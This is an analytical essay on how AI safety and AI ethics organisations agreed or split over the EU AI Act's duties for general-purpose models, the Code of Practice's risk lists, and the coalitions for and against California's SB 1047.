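On 25 October 2022, ten organisations sent the European Parliament a letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source*, asking for duties on the original developers. Eight were digital-rights and civil-liberties groups, including EDRi, Access Now and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The other two were the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, a think tank that works on the governance of advanced AI.

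The signers wanted to assign each duty to whoever could carry it out. Providers would manage risks, maintain data quality, write technical documentation and test for accuracy, regardless of how they later sold the model. Deployers would supervise the system and run checks specific to their own use. In the hiring example, the large company would test the model for bias in general, and the start-up would check how it ranked real applicants. The signers argued that one model may underlie several hundred products, so a fault in it would affect all of them, and they doubted that the businesses using the model could find or repair it.

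All the harms they listed had already happened. Models had spread extremist content, encouraged self-harm, shown bias against Muslims and revealed personal data. The letter doesn't mention extinction, but the Future of Life Institute didn't need that mention, because a duty to manage risks before sale would also cover a model that helped people make weapons. Each side could support the rule for its own reasons, as Stix and Maas had suggested the year before.

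The institute probably did more than sign the letter. The letter takes its definition of general-purpose AI from a paper co-written by the institute's Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk. The letter's sentence on deployers' duties also reappears almost word for word in the position paper that Brakel and Uuk wrote nine months later. The institute may have helped draft the letter, or it may have reused the wording because it liked it.

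### The brief of April 2023

The organisations at the centre of AI ethics made a similar demand in April 2023, about two weeks after the dispute over the pause letter. According to the AI Now Institute, its own Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West led the work with Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of DAIR and three others. Their brief makes five points:

1. Lawmakers should define general-purpose AI broadly. A law about chatbots would miss image-recognition models, and also the duller statistical models that people adapt to predict health risks or allocate welfare benefits.
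2. The models carry risks of their own, whatever people use them for. They can produce hate speech or repeat phone numbers and medical documents from their training data, and a company that adapts a model can't reliably remove these faults.
3. The law should cover the whole life of a product, starting with the collection of data. Otherwise a developer can profit from a distant use of its model without answering for it.
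4. A developer should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The brief compares the Council's Article 4c to privacy notices, which rarely inform anybody.
5. Regulators should not rely on a few narrow tests. A facial-recognition system can score well on average and do much worse for women and racial minorities, and researchers had few agreed tests for new language models.

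Safety advocates could accept the second, third and fourth points almost unchanged, since a customer can't reliably remove a model's knowledge of pathogens either. The Future of Life Institute also wanted a broad definition, although the first point looks harder for safety advocates to accept because a model that allocates welfare benefits is not going to cause a catastrophe.

More than 50 people and organisations signed. The ethics advocates included Gebru, Hanna, Meredith Whittaker, Abeba Birhane, and Matthias Spielkamp and Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch. The safety advocates included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Stephen Cave, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Olle Häggström, who have all written about the gap between the two communities, also signed. Nobody from the Future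 of Life Institute signed. Gebru and Hendrycks signed the same text a few weeks after the pause letter and a few weeks before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

However, Hendrycks signed as an individual. The brief's nine institutional signatories include AI Now, DAIR, Mozilla and AlgorithmWatch, but no safety organisation. The brief is good evidence that many safety researchers could accept a text that ethics advocates had written, but not that safety organisations campaigned for it.

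The brief was easier to sign than the pause letter because signatories had to agree on less. Kak and colleagues mostly stuck to which models the law should cover and who should be responsible at each stage, and said that people might have deeper objections to the Act. They didn't ask anyone to endorse a view about digital minds or the far future. It may also have mattered that Gebru helped write the brief in April, after the Future of Life Institute had cited her work in March to support a letter she disliked.

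The agreement continued after the spring. In July Brakel and Uuk asked lawmakers to delete Article 4c, arguing that it would leave small companies with all the work of complying. In September AlgorithmWatch asked for the same deletion in *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), written after a workshop with academics and other campaigners, and called the clause a dangerous loophole, as the April brief had. AlgorithmWatch also wanted both providers and deployers to assess how their systems affect discrimination, workers' rights, copyright and the environment, and to publish the results. Its list of harms was longer than the Future of Life Institute's, but the duties would fall on the same companies.

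### The attempt to exempt foundation models

In June 2023, Parliament voted for duties on the developers of foundation models, which are large models that others adapt. Developers would have to show that they had reduced risks to fundamental rights, checked their data for bias and limited their environmental impact. That autumn, opposition from France, Germany and Italy nearly derailed the negotiations, as Bram Vranken of the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory describes in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. The start-ups Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had been pressing their governments to resist the rules. Mistral's lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister with good access to President Macron.

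According to Vranken, 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry, as were 66% of those held by members of Parliament. These figures measure access rather than influence. The companies also had an argument, since Mistral was trying to compete with American firms many times its size, and a duty that Google could easily afford might have hurt it.

Safety and rights campaigners answered with an argument from the October letter. ControlAI, a safety group, campaigned against the exemption in November and December. It said the exemption would leave the most powerful models unregulated, and that small businesses building on them would be liable for faults they hadn't caused (ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*). This is a good reply to the case for protecting European start-ups, since far more of them use a foundation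 model than build one.

About two weeks before the final talks, the campaigning organisation Avaaz and 11 others sent negotiators a letter, reproduced in Avaaz's *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*. They demanded that every public body and company assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before deploying it, and that negotiators reject voluntary codes of conduct as a substitute for law on general-purpose models. The signers included a federation of public-service unions, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory and the Future of Life Institute. They argued that voluntary codes had failed to control disinformation and hate speech on social media, and that platforms made serious changes only after the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, required them to.

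The Future of Life Institute's request for an assessment of fundamental rights was new. Such an assessment is mainly a check on deployers and has little to do with a model escaping human control. The institute backed this rights demand in the same letter where rights groups backed its demand about models.

Negotiators rejected the full exemption on 8 December. ControlAI counts this among its achievements, but Parliament had wanted the duties since June and many others had lobbied for them, so it is hard to give any one group the credit. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation with the German group LobbyControl, describes the same deal as a severe weakening, because important safeguards ended up in a voluntary code of practice. Both accounts are partly right, since the law did put duties on developers but left much of the detail until later. It also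 kept the assessments of fundamental rights, but narrowed them to public authorities and some private companies.

### Two tiers of duties

The final Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Developers of lower-tier models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Gebru and her co-authors had asked for disclosure of training data in their reply to the pause letter, though a summary is less than they wanted.

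The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also do the following:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it may pose across the EU;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, a new unit of the Commission;
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and qualify. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

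This was only a partial victory for the signers of the October letter, who had wanted full duties for all general-purpose systems. Suppose half of Europe's employers screen applicants with a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Unless the Commission moves the model into the systemic-risk tier, its developer has to document it but doesn't have to assess systemic risks. A compute threshold is more useful to people who worry mainly about what the most capable models can do than to people who worry about how many decisions a mediocre model makes.

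The threshold was also becoming outdated quickly. The experts who later drafted the safety rules assumed that only five to 15 companies would fall into the upper tier. In a July 2025 statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or use other measures.

### Surveillance and policing

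The groups had never had the same list of concerns. In July 2023, as the final negotiations began, about 150 organisations published a joint statement, *EU Trilogues* (2023). EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and nine others had drafted it. The Future of Life Institute did not sign, but published its own position paper the same month. The two texts overlap very little:

| Demand | EDRi and its allies | Future of Life Institute |
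| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public | Yes, without exceptions | No mention |
| Ban on predictive policing | Yes | No mention |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Yes | No mention |
| Right to complain to a regulator | Yes | No mention |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | One general request | Most of the paper |
| Outside assessment of those models | No mention | Yes |
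| Checks on developers' business customers | No mention | Yes |

The Future of Life Institute cited biometric identification in its paper only as a precedent. The draft Act already provided for outside assessment of live biometric identification, and the institute wanted the same for general-purpose models. EDRi and its allies wanted police and companies to stop using live biometric identification in public altogether, rather than have it assessed.

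EDRi and its allies objected to letting companies decide whether their own systems were risky enough to regulate, and wanted to remove that step. Brakel and Uuk also objected, calling it a potential conflict of interest, but they asked for strong central enforcement if it stayed, and for a wider definition of significant risk.

This doesn't mean that the institute supported police surveillance, since an organisation with a small Brussels team may sensibly leave the subject to the 150 groups already working on it. But negotiators trade one clause for another. If governments had offered to accept duties on models in exchange for looser rules on police cameras, the two sides would have valued the offer very differently.

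The institute came closest to the subject in the Avaaz letter. Avaaz published the letter alongside the case of the Top 600, a Dutch police list. An automated system had wrongly labelled people on the list as potential criminals, and police repeatedly stopped or arrested those listed. Avaaz argued that a compulsory rights assessment would have prevented this. That seems optimistic, because a police force could carry out the assessment and still keep the list. An assessment is also much less than the ban that EDRi and its allies wanted. The final Act still lets police use live facial recognition in public for some purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims.

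### Discrimination moves to the optional list

The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition also includes harm to fundamental rights. These two parts are hard to reconcile for discrimination. A new model that marks down women's job applications may do serious harm, but much weaker models have done the same, so the harm may not be "specific" to advanced capabilities.

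The code of practice interprets this. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in some other way. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and around 1,000 participants could comment. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups responsible for the safety chapter. Markus Anderljung, who had signed the April 2023 brief, was one of their vice-chairs.

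The first draft of the Code of Practice appeared on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. It listed large-scale discrimination as one of six systemic risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, still required every company in the upper tier to treat "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk. This category covered bias that spreads from a model to many other products, but not deliberate misuse. Privacy and surveillance were already on a separate list of risks that companies only had to consider.

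The position of each risk then changed as follows:

| Risk | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of human control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
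| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Optional | Company must consider it |
| Privacy | Company must consider it | Optional | Company must consider it |
| Sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | Company must consider it | Optional | Company must consider it |

Between the second and third drafts, Google and Microsoft both argued for moving discrimination to the optional list. Corporate Europe Observatory saw their confidential papers and found that the two companies used identical wording. This is strong evidence that they coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the drafters gave their own reasons for it.

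CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of an American digital-rights organisation, sets out and answers these reasons in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It says the drafters read "specific to" to mean that advanced capabilities must cause the risk. That is a natural reading of the words, but it does not easily explain why recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

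CDT also cites research in which larger language models could be more biased against speakers of African American English, even though they processed the dialect better. If that is right, this bias grows with model size and might qualify even on the narrow reading. Evidence from one dialect isn't enough to show that discrimination in general grows with model size, since other biases may shrink as models improve.

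The drafters' other main reason was that existing laws dealt better with these harms. CDT found gaps in all of them:

- The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses don't apply to most products. A shop can put a biased model behind its chatbot without having to check it for bias.
- Even a company that builds a high-risk system has to reduce only the risks it can reasonably deal with through its own design or through information for users, and a bias inside somebody else's model may not be one of them.
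- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- Lawyers were still working out how the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, applied to AI models.

This is CDT's best argument, because it connects the list of harms to the earlier agreement about responsibility. If the developer doesn't have to look for discrimination, the start-up in the hiring example has to look for it alone, with little information about the model. The third draft therefore undid part of what the signers of the October letter had asked for, even though it didn't change the wording on who counted as a provider.

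CDT and others sent the Commission *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) at the end of March. They objected that a company would now choose which of these risks to investigate, and that outside assessors would look only at the ones it chose. They also quoted the drafters' aim to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by building on frameworks that many companies already used. That approach was bound to favour the risks companies had chosen to study, and several of the frameworks, including Meta's and Google's, left out bias altogether.

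The signers included ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Avaaz, but also The Future Society and Pour Demain, two think tanks concerned with advanced AI. The Future Society had also signed the October letter, so at least one organisation from the AI safety side supported rights groups on both responsibility and the list of harms. The Future of Life Institute didn't sign, but neither did EDRi, Access Now or AlgorithmWatch, so not signing is weak evidence of an organisation's views.

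Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech" in trying to help innovation. In the quoted remarks, he discusses the companies' influence but not discrimination. METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the attack on Hugging Face, used the third draft to write a sample safety plan. *Safety and Security Framework* covers the four compulsory risks, though METR said this was not its idea of an ideal framework.

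The known requests to make assessing discrimination risks optional came from companies, and no safety group is on record as asking for it. But safety groups had less reason to fight the change, because their main concerns were weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and assessing those risks stayed compulsory. The second draft had also favoured risks that develop fast, spread from one system to another or can't be reversed, and safety advocates argued for special laws on much the same grounds. Discrimination fits those criteria less well because it often builds up slowly, through thousands of decisions that a court could in theory correct.

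Rights groups were also at a disadvantage in the drafting. The companies had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to submit questions in advance and could respond in meetings only with emojis. Civil-society groups got a workshop after the third draft, but Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said they were told at that point that only minor changes were possible. Reporters Without Borders quit the drafting process. Others stayed because they feared that the minimum standards would drop further without them.

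### The final code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, partly reversed the change. A company in the upper tier must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also search for other systemic risks, in three steps:

1. The company lists risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and the concentration of power.
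2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk. To be systemic, a risk has to be specific to advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products that use the model.
3. It decides which risks on the list are systemic, and then has to analyse each of them and decide whether the danger is acceptable.

Under the final code, a company whose model might help someone make a pathogen goes straight to analyzing that risk. If a model marks down women's job applications, the company has to consider discrimination, but it could stop at the second step by arguing that older models were just as biased. For rights groups, the final code is clearly better than the third draft, which listed these harms for "potential consideration", but worse than the second draft, which would have required the company to investigate.

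The human rights group WITNESS had a similarly mixed reaction in its publication *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The group's policy manager, Bruna Martins dos Santos, called the final text "more balanced" than the drafts but thought it put companies' interests ahead of requests for stronger rights protection.

The code normally requires companies to have outside evaluators test a model before it goes on the market. Companies can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they look early for qualified evaluators and find none. In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, thought outside audits before release would be effective. Under the code, though, outside evaluators test only for the systemic risks the company has identified. Those risks always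 include help with weapons, but they include bias only if the company decides at the third step that they should.

The AI Office can challenge that decision. Its enforcement powers were due to begin in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). In their July 2025 statement, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to clarify that the upper-tier duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. That would keep regulators focused on a few companies, which the chairs thought necessary. It would also make it easier for a company to leave discrimination out, shortly before Access Now and other rights groups began defending different parts of the Act from deletion.

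## Who supported and opposed SB 1047

SB 1047 dealt only with catastrophes, so it never required developers to assess the risk of discrimination. In Europe, the list of risks that developers had to assess included discrimination at first but later did not. Ethics advocates still had some reason to support SB 1047, because it contained several things they had asked for in Europe, including duties on developers and outside audits.

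### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting a covered model would therefore have had no duties under the bill.

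Developers had to guard against four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms to public safety and security that are just as grave.

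Discrimination would not count as a critical harm under SB 1047, no matter how much money people lost. If a model that sets wages underpaid a million women by $1,000 each, the loss would be $1 billion, twice the bill's threshold, but pay discrimination isn't normally a crime under California's Penal Code or a threat to public safety.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check compliance with it. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as theft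 of the model or a failure of its controls. The duty to assess a model before use didn't apply to use purely for training or evaluation, so it might not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, but the duties on security, shutdown and incident reports could have.

The attorney general could seek damages, a court order, or a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum fine would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The fines applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers.

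SB 1047 would have barred developers from punishing employees for telling the state that a company was breaking its rules, or that any model, even one too small for the bill to cover, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) connects this protection with both AI safety and AI ethics advocates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who thinks AI could contribute to human extinction, called for such protection in June 2024. Google employees had spoken out in 2021, after the company fired the leaders of its Ethical AI team, including Timnit Gebru.

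The protection would have done less for someone in the Google team's position. It would not have covered an employee who told the state about a biased model, because bias isn't a critical harm, though other California law already protected people who reported illegal conduct. The bill also required an anonymous channel inside the company for reporting breaches of any law, including illegal discrimination.

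The public computing cluster, CalCompute, was meant to help start-ups, academics and community groups develop AI. The bill only set up a 14-member consortium to plan it, and even that depended on money in a later budget. The consortium could include union representatives, consumer advocates and "ethicists". The nine-member Board of Frontier Models had more power, since it would approve safety guidance and rules for auditors. It had seats reserved for experts in fields including weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, but not civil rights.

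### What the amendments removed

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists ten amended versions between March and August 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the version considered in April also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations. Developers who matched that performance with less computing power would therefore have had the same duties. By early June, Senator Wiener had dropped that clause and added the $100 million threshold, which he said left start-ups "free to innovate without any new burdens" (MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*).

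Later in June an Assembly committee made further changes, which it explains in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). On 15 August, Wiener announced the largest set of concessions. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, goes through these for one of the sponsors and gives the objection that most of them answered. The main changes were as follows:

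| Month | Before | After | Whom it was meant to satisfy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | Smaller models of similar ability covered | Only models costing over $100 million | Start-ups |
| June | Exemption for models that developers certified as harmless before training | No exemption | Business groups that called the test impossible, and the committee itself |
| June | Unclear duty to shut down copies of a model | Only copies the developer controls | Open-source developers |
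| June | Optional accreditation of outside auditors | Compulsory audits from 2028 | The committee |
| August | New state agency, the Frontier Model Division | Duties moved to an existing agency | Critics of the overhead |
| August | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" | Developers who said they couldn't foresee every harm |
| August | False certification punishable as perjury | No new criminal liability | Business groups |
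| August | Fines possible before any harm | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat | Critics of premature enforcement |
| August | Fine-tuning threshold in operations only | Also over $10 million | Open-source developers |
| August | Uniform public prices for computing power and model access | No rule on prices | Start-ups and larger companies |

Most of these changes responded to concerns from companies or open-source developers. The open-source developers reasonably worried that someone could make a safe model dangerous with very little extra training, and that the original developer might get the blame. The committee noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion. Another August amendment clarified that a developer was liable only if its model had materially helped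 the person who caused the harm.

The most important concession was probably the change to reasonable care, the standard courts already apply in negligence cases. A developer would have to show that it had been as careful as a reasonable developer would be, instead of showing in advance that its model was safe enough.

Some amendments made the bill stricter, though. The final version brought audits forward from 2028 to 2026 and made companies publish their safety plans and audit reports, with secrets removed. But the audits were annual, whereas the June version would have required an auditor's certificate before release.

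Wiener said he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Anthropic then judged the bill good on balance, while OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. No amendment added discrimination or privacy to the list of harms, which is unsurprising because no AI ethics organisation had filed a position asking for it.

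### The three sponsors

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supplied technical expertise and a link to well-known scientists. Its letter in the April analysis quotes the 2023 statement on extinction and a warning from METR that developers now needed to check whether new models could copy themselves or cause a catastrophe. Encode Justice mobilized young supporters. It began with a typical AI ethics cause, as Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 while campaigning against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-assessment algorithms.

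Economic Security California Action raised concerns about monopoly, telling the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models and could offer better prices to businesses they favoured. To address this, it argued most specifically for the rule requiring uniform public prices, which Wiener removed in August. The group kept supporting the bill, and its *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) praises CalCompute as a way to give more people access to AI, although CalCompute had no guaranteed funding.

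The sponsors also used one another's arguments. The two main witnesses for the bill at the Assembly committee's hearing on 18 June came from Encode Justice and Economic Security (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). Ari Kagan, speaking for Economic Security, warned about a collapse of the electric grid and another pandemic. Revanur, speaking for Encode Justice, said that people had been "robbed of a say" in how companies develop AI. The lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave only her name and her client's position. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, was there to answer technical questions.

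This is the best evidence of an alliance in the campaign, because a group concerned with corporate power gave up something it wanted and still argued publicly for a bill about catastrophes. But the alliance was between AI safety advocates and anti-monopoly campaigners. Encode Justice is the only sponsor that could be counted as an AI ethics group, and by 2024 it worked on both kinds of harm.

### The positions on file

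The Assembly committee's June analysis lists 39 supporters, two organisations that would support the bill if the author amended it, and 21 opponents. The categories below are approximate because some of the smaller organisations are hard to classify.

| Type of organisation | Support | Support if amended | Oppose, or oppose unless amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety groups | 13 | 0 | 0 |
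| AI ethics organisations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digital-rights groups | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Youth groups | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Women's groups | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other advocacy and community groups | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Universities | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies and investors | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Trade and business associations | 0 | 0 | 19 |

The companies in favour were mostly start-ups such as Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. The large developers do not appear by name at this stage, but some of the opposing associations represented them. Associations for land-title companies and for firms that put up barriers around roadworks also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, which may explain why groups with little connection to AI took a position.

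The June list is also incomplete. The Future of Life Institute was on the April list but not the June one, although its representative, Landon Klein, spoke in favour of the bill at the June hearing. ForHumanity was also missing in June. It may have withdrawn its support or just not written to the second committee.

Still, clerical error cannot explain why neither list includes any AI ethics organisations. Wiener's public quarrel that summer was with the investment firm a16z and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, which were campaigning against the bill. He published a letter accusing them of making inflammatory and inaccurate statements. A few days later he told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

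### Unions, actors and women's groups

The coalition became much broader after June. When Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, its sponsors had the support of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the food workers' union UFCW, the iron workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the National Organization for Women. It is harder to establish why these organisations supported the bill.

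SEIU California was already on the June list. Kimberly Rosenberger arrived late to the hearing and gave only her name, the union and its position. The bill's text may help explain that position. In June, CalCompute's planners were to come from laboratories, universities, professional associations and business. By August, the bill had added representatives of "impacted workforce labor organizations" and a provision on how the project could give priority to existing public-sector workers. SEIU represents many of California's state employees. It's not certain that the union asked for these changes, but they gave it a direct interest in a bill that was otherwise about weapons and cyberattacks.

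SAG-AFTRA had a more obvious concern, since studios can use AI to imitate actors. However, Newsom had just signed two other bills on digital replicas, so the union didn't need SB 1047 for that protection. More than 120 actors and producers thanked him for those laws in a letter and wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone", The Verge reported. Many of them belonged to SAG-AFTRA, which had sent its own letter. They may not have been speaking for the union, but their letter is consistent with its support for a bill that did nothing specific for actors.

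The National Organization for Women supported the bill, but the notice on its website, *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*, mentions its letter to Newsom without giving reasons. The bill did not cover sexual deepfakes or biased hiring, which women's groups have good reason to worry about. The organisation may have feared a catastrophe, or it may have wanted someone to regulate large technology companies.

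### AI Now, DAIR and the digital-rights groups

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who had co-led the 2023 brief on Europe's rules, told ABC News she was glad that SB 1047 tried to deal with harms before products reached the market (*What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California*). She added that many current risks remained unaddressed, including bias in algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets healthcare.

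Myers West complained that the bill covered too few harms, but she didn't suggest that California should reject it for that reason. She also approved of the feature that industry disliked most, the duties that applied before a product caused any damage. In this one interview she neither endorsed nor opposed the bill, but her comments suggest that AI Now was more sympathetic to it than opposed.

DAIR appears on neither committee's list, and neither it nor Gebru personally seems to have made a public statement for or against the bill, though either may have commented somewhere less visible. A small research institute had plenty of reasons not to take a position on a California bill, so DAIR's silence isn't evidence of hostility.

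In June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group based in San Francisco, was willing to support the bill if it was amended. Its lobbyist, Dani Kando-Kaiser, spoke during the time for opponents, which surprised the committee's chair. Oakland Privacy, a local anti-surveillance group, took the same position as EFF. Both groups were closer to the bill's sponsors than to the Chamber of Commerce. Neither the hearing transcript nor the committee's analysis specifies the amendments they wanted, so it is unclear whether Wiener's later concessions satisfied them.

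Accountable Tech went further and organised a petition for SB 1047 that more than 7,000 people signed. When the bill passed the Assembly, the group called it a "landmark bill" (Accountable Tech, 2024). Accountable Tech campaigns against the power of large technology companies and had published a framework for AI regulation with AI Now in 2023, so an organisation could evidently share much of AI Now's analysis and still campaign for a law on catastrophic risk.

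### The academics for and against

Individual researchers were more willing to take sides than their organisations. About 80 academics signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, telling Newsom that they had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address" but all wanted him to sign it. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all well known for warning about extinction; Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute; and William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who developed longtermism.

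A few people whose work is closer to AI ethics also supported SB 1047. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had argued in Nature in 2020 that people should ask how AI shifts power, rather than whether it is good or fair. Lydia Liu of Princeton studies how fairness rules affect the groups they are supposed to help. Hany Farid of Berkeley, best known for detecting deepfakes, also co-wrote a study of the accuracy and fairness of software that predicts reoffending. Three people are too few to represent a field, but their support shows that someone could share the ethics community's concerns and want the bill to pass.

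The signers mainly argued that companies under pressure to release models quickly need a reason to be careful. They pointed out that developers had already promised, at a summit in Seoul, to test for severe risks and not to release a model whose risks they couldn't reduce enough. They also argued that liability would stop a release only if the developer itself thought the risk was too high, but a company can fear an expensive lawsuit even over a model it believes is safe.

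The signers had a better answer to the demand to regulate applications instead of models. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power station, there may be no business deploying an application that a regulator could inspect. The criminal should be held responsible, but won't be deterred by a rule about risk assessments and can't pay for the damage. The developer may be the only law-abiding party able to prevent the attack. Many of the signers depended on open-weight models for research. They accepted that regulating models might discourage some of these releases, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is out.

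The academic opponents were more worried about losing those models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would harm open-source development and university research. She also complained that it ignored bias and deepfakes. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis had quoted her warning that public research was falling behind industry to help justify CalCompute, a planned computing cluster. She and the bill's supporters agreed that this was a problem, but she expected the liability rules to hurt universities more than CalCompute would help them.

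A separate *Open Letter* asked Newsom to veto the bill. Its signatories included Surya Ganguli, a Stanford neuroscientist, but also many founders, engineers and investors, among them a partner at a16z, so it is weaker evidence of academic opinion than the letter in favour. The AI Alliance, launched by IBM and Meta in 2023, includes universities among its members. It argued that "technically infeasible requirements" would contradict the bill's aim of making AI accessible to academics and start-ups (AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*). Mozilla and Hugging Face also objected out of concern for open models.

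Jeremy Howard also opposed the bill. In 2023, he, Seth Lazar and Arvind Narayanan had argued that more urgent risks deserved more weight than runaway AI, but in the remark quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, he objects to "undue burdens on AI development". His objection there is about cost and innovation, and a bill that also covered discrimination would presumably have been more burdensome.

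### Present harms as an argument against the bill

Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, attacked the bill for neglecting present harms. Its policy director, Todd O'Boyle, accused the legislature of "passing laws based on science fiction fantasies" and wanted lawmakers to address real-life harms instead (Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*). Two years later, California's attorney general used the same phrase while suing OpenAI, but to argue that the company should be liable.

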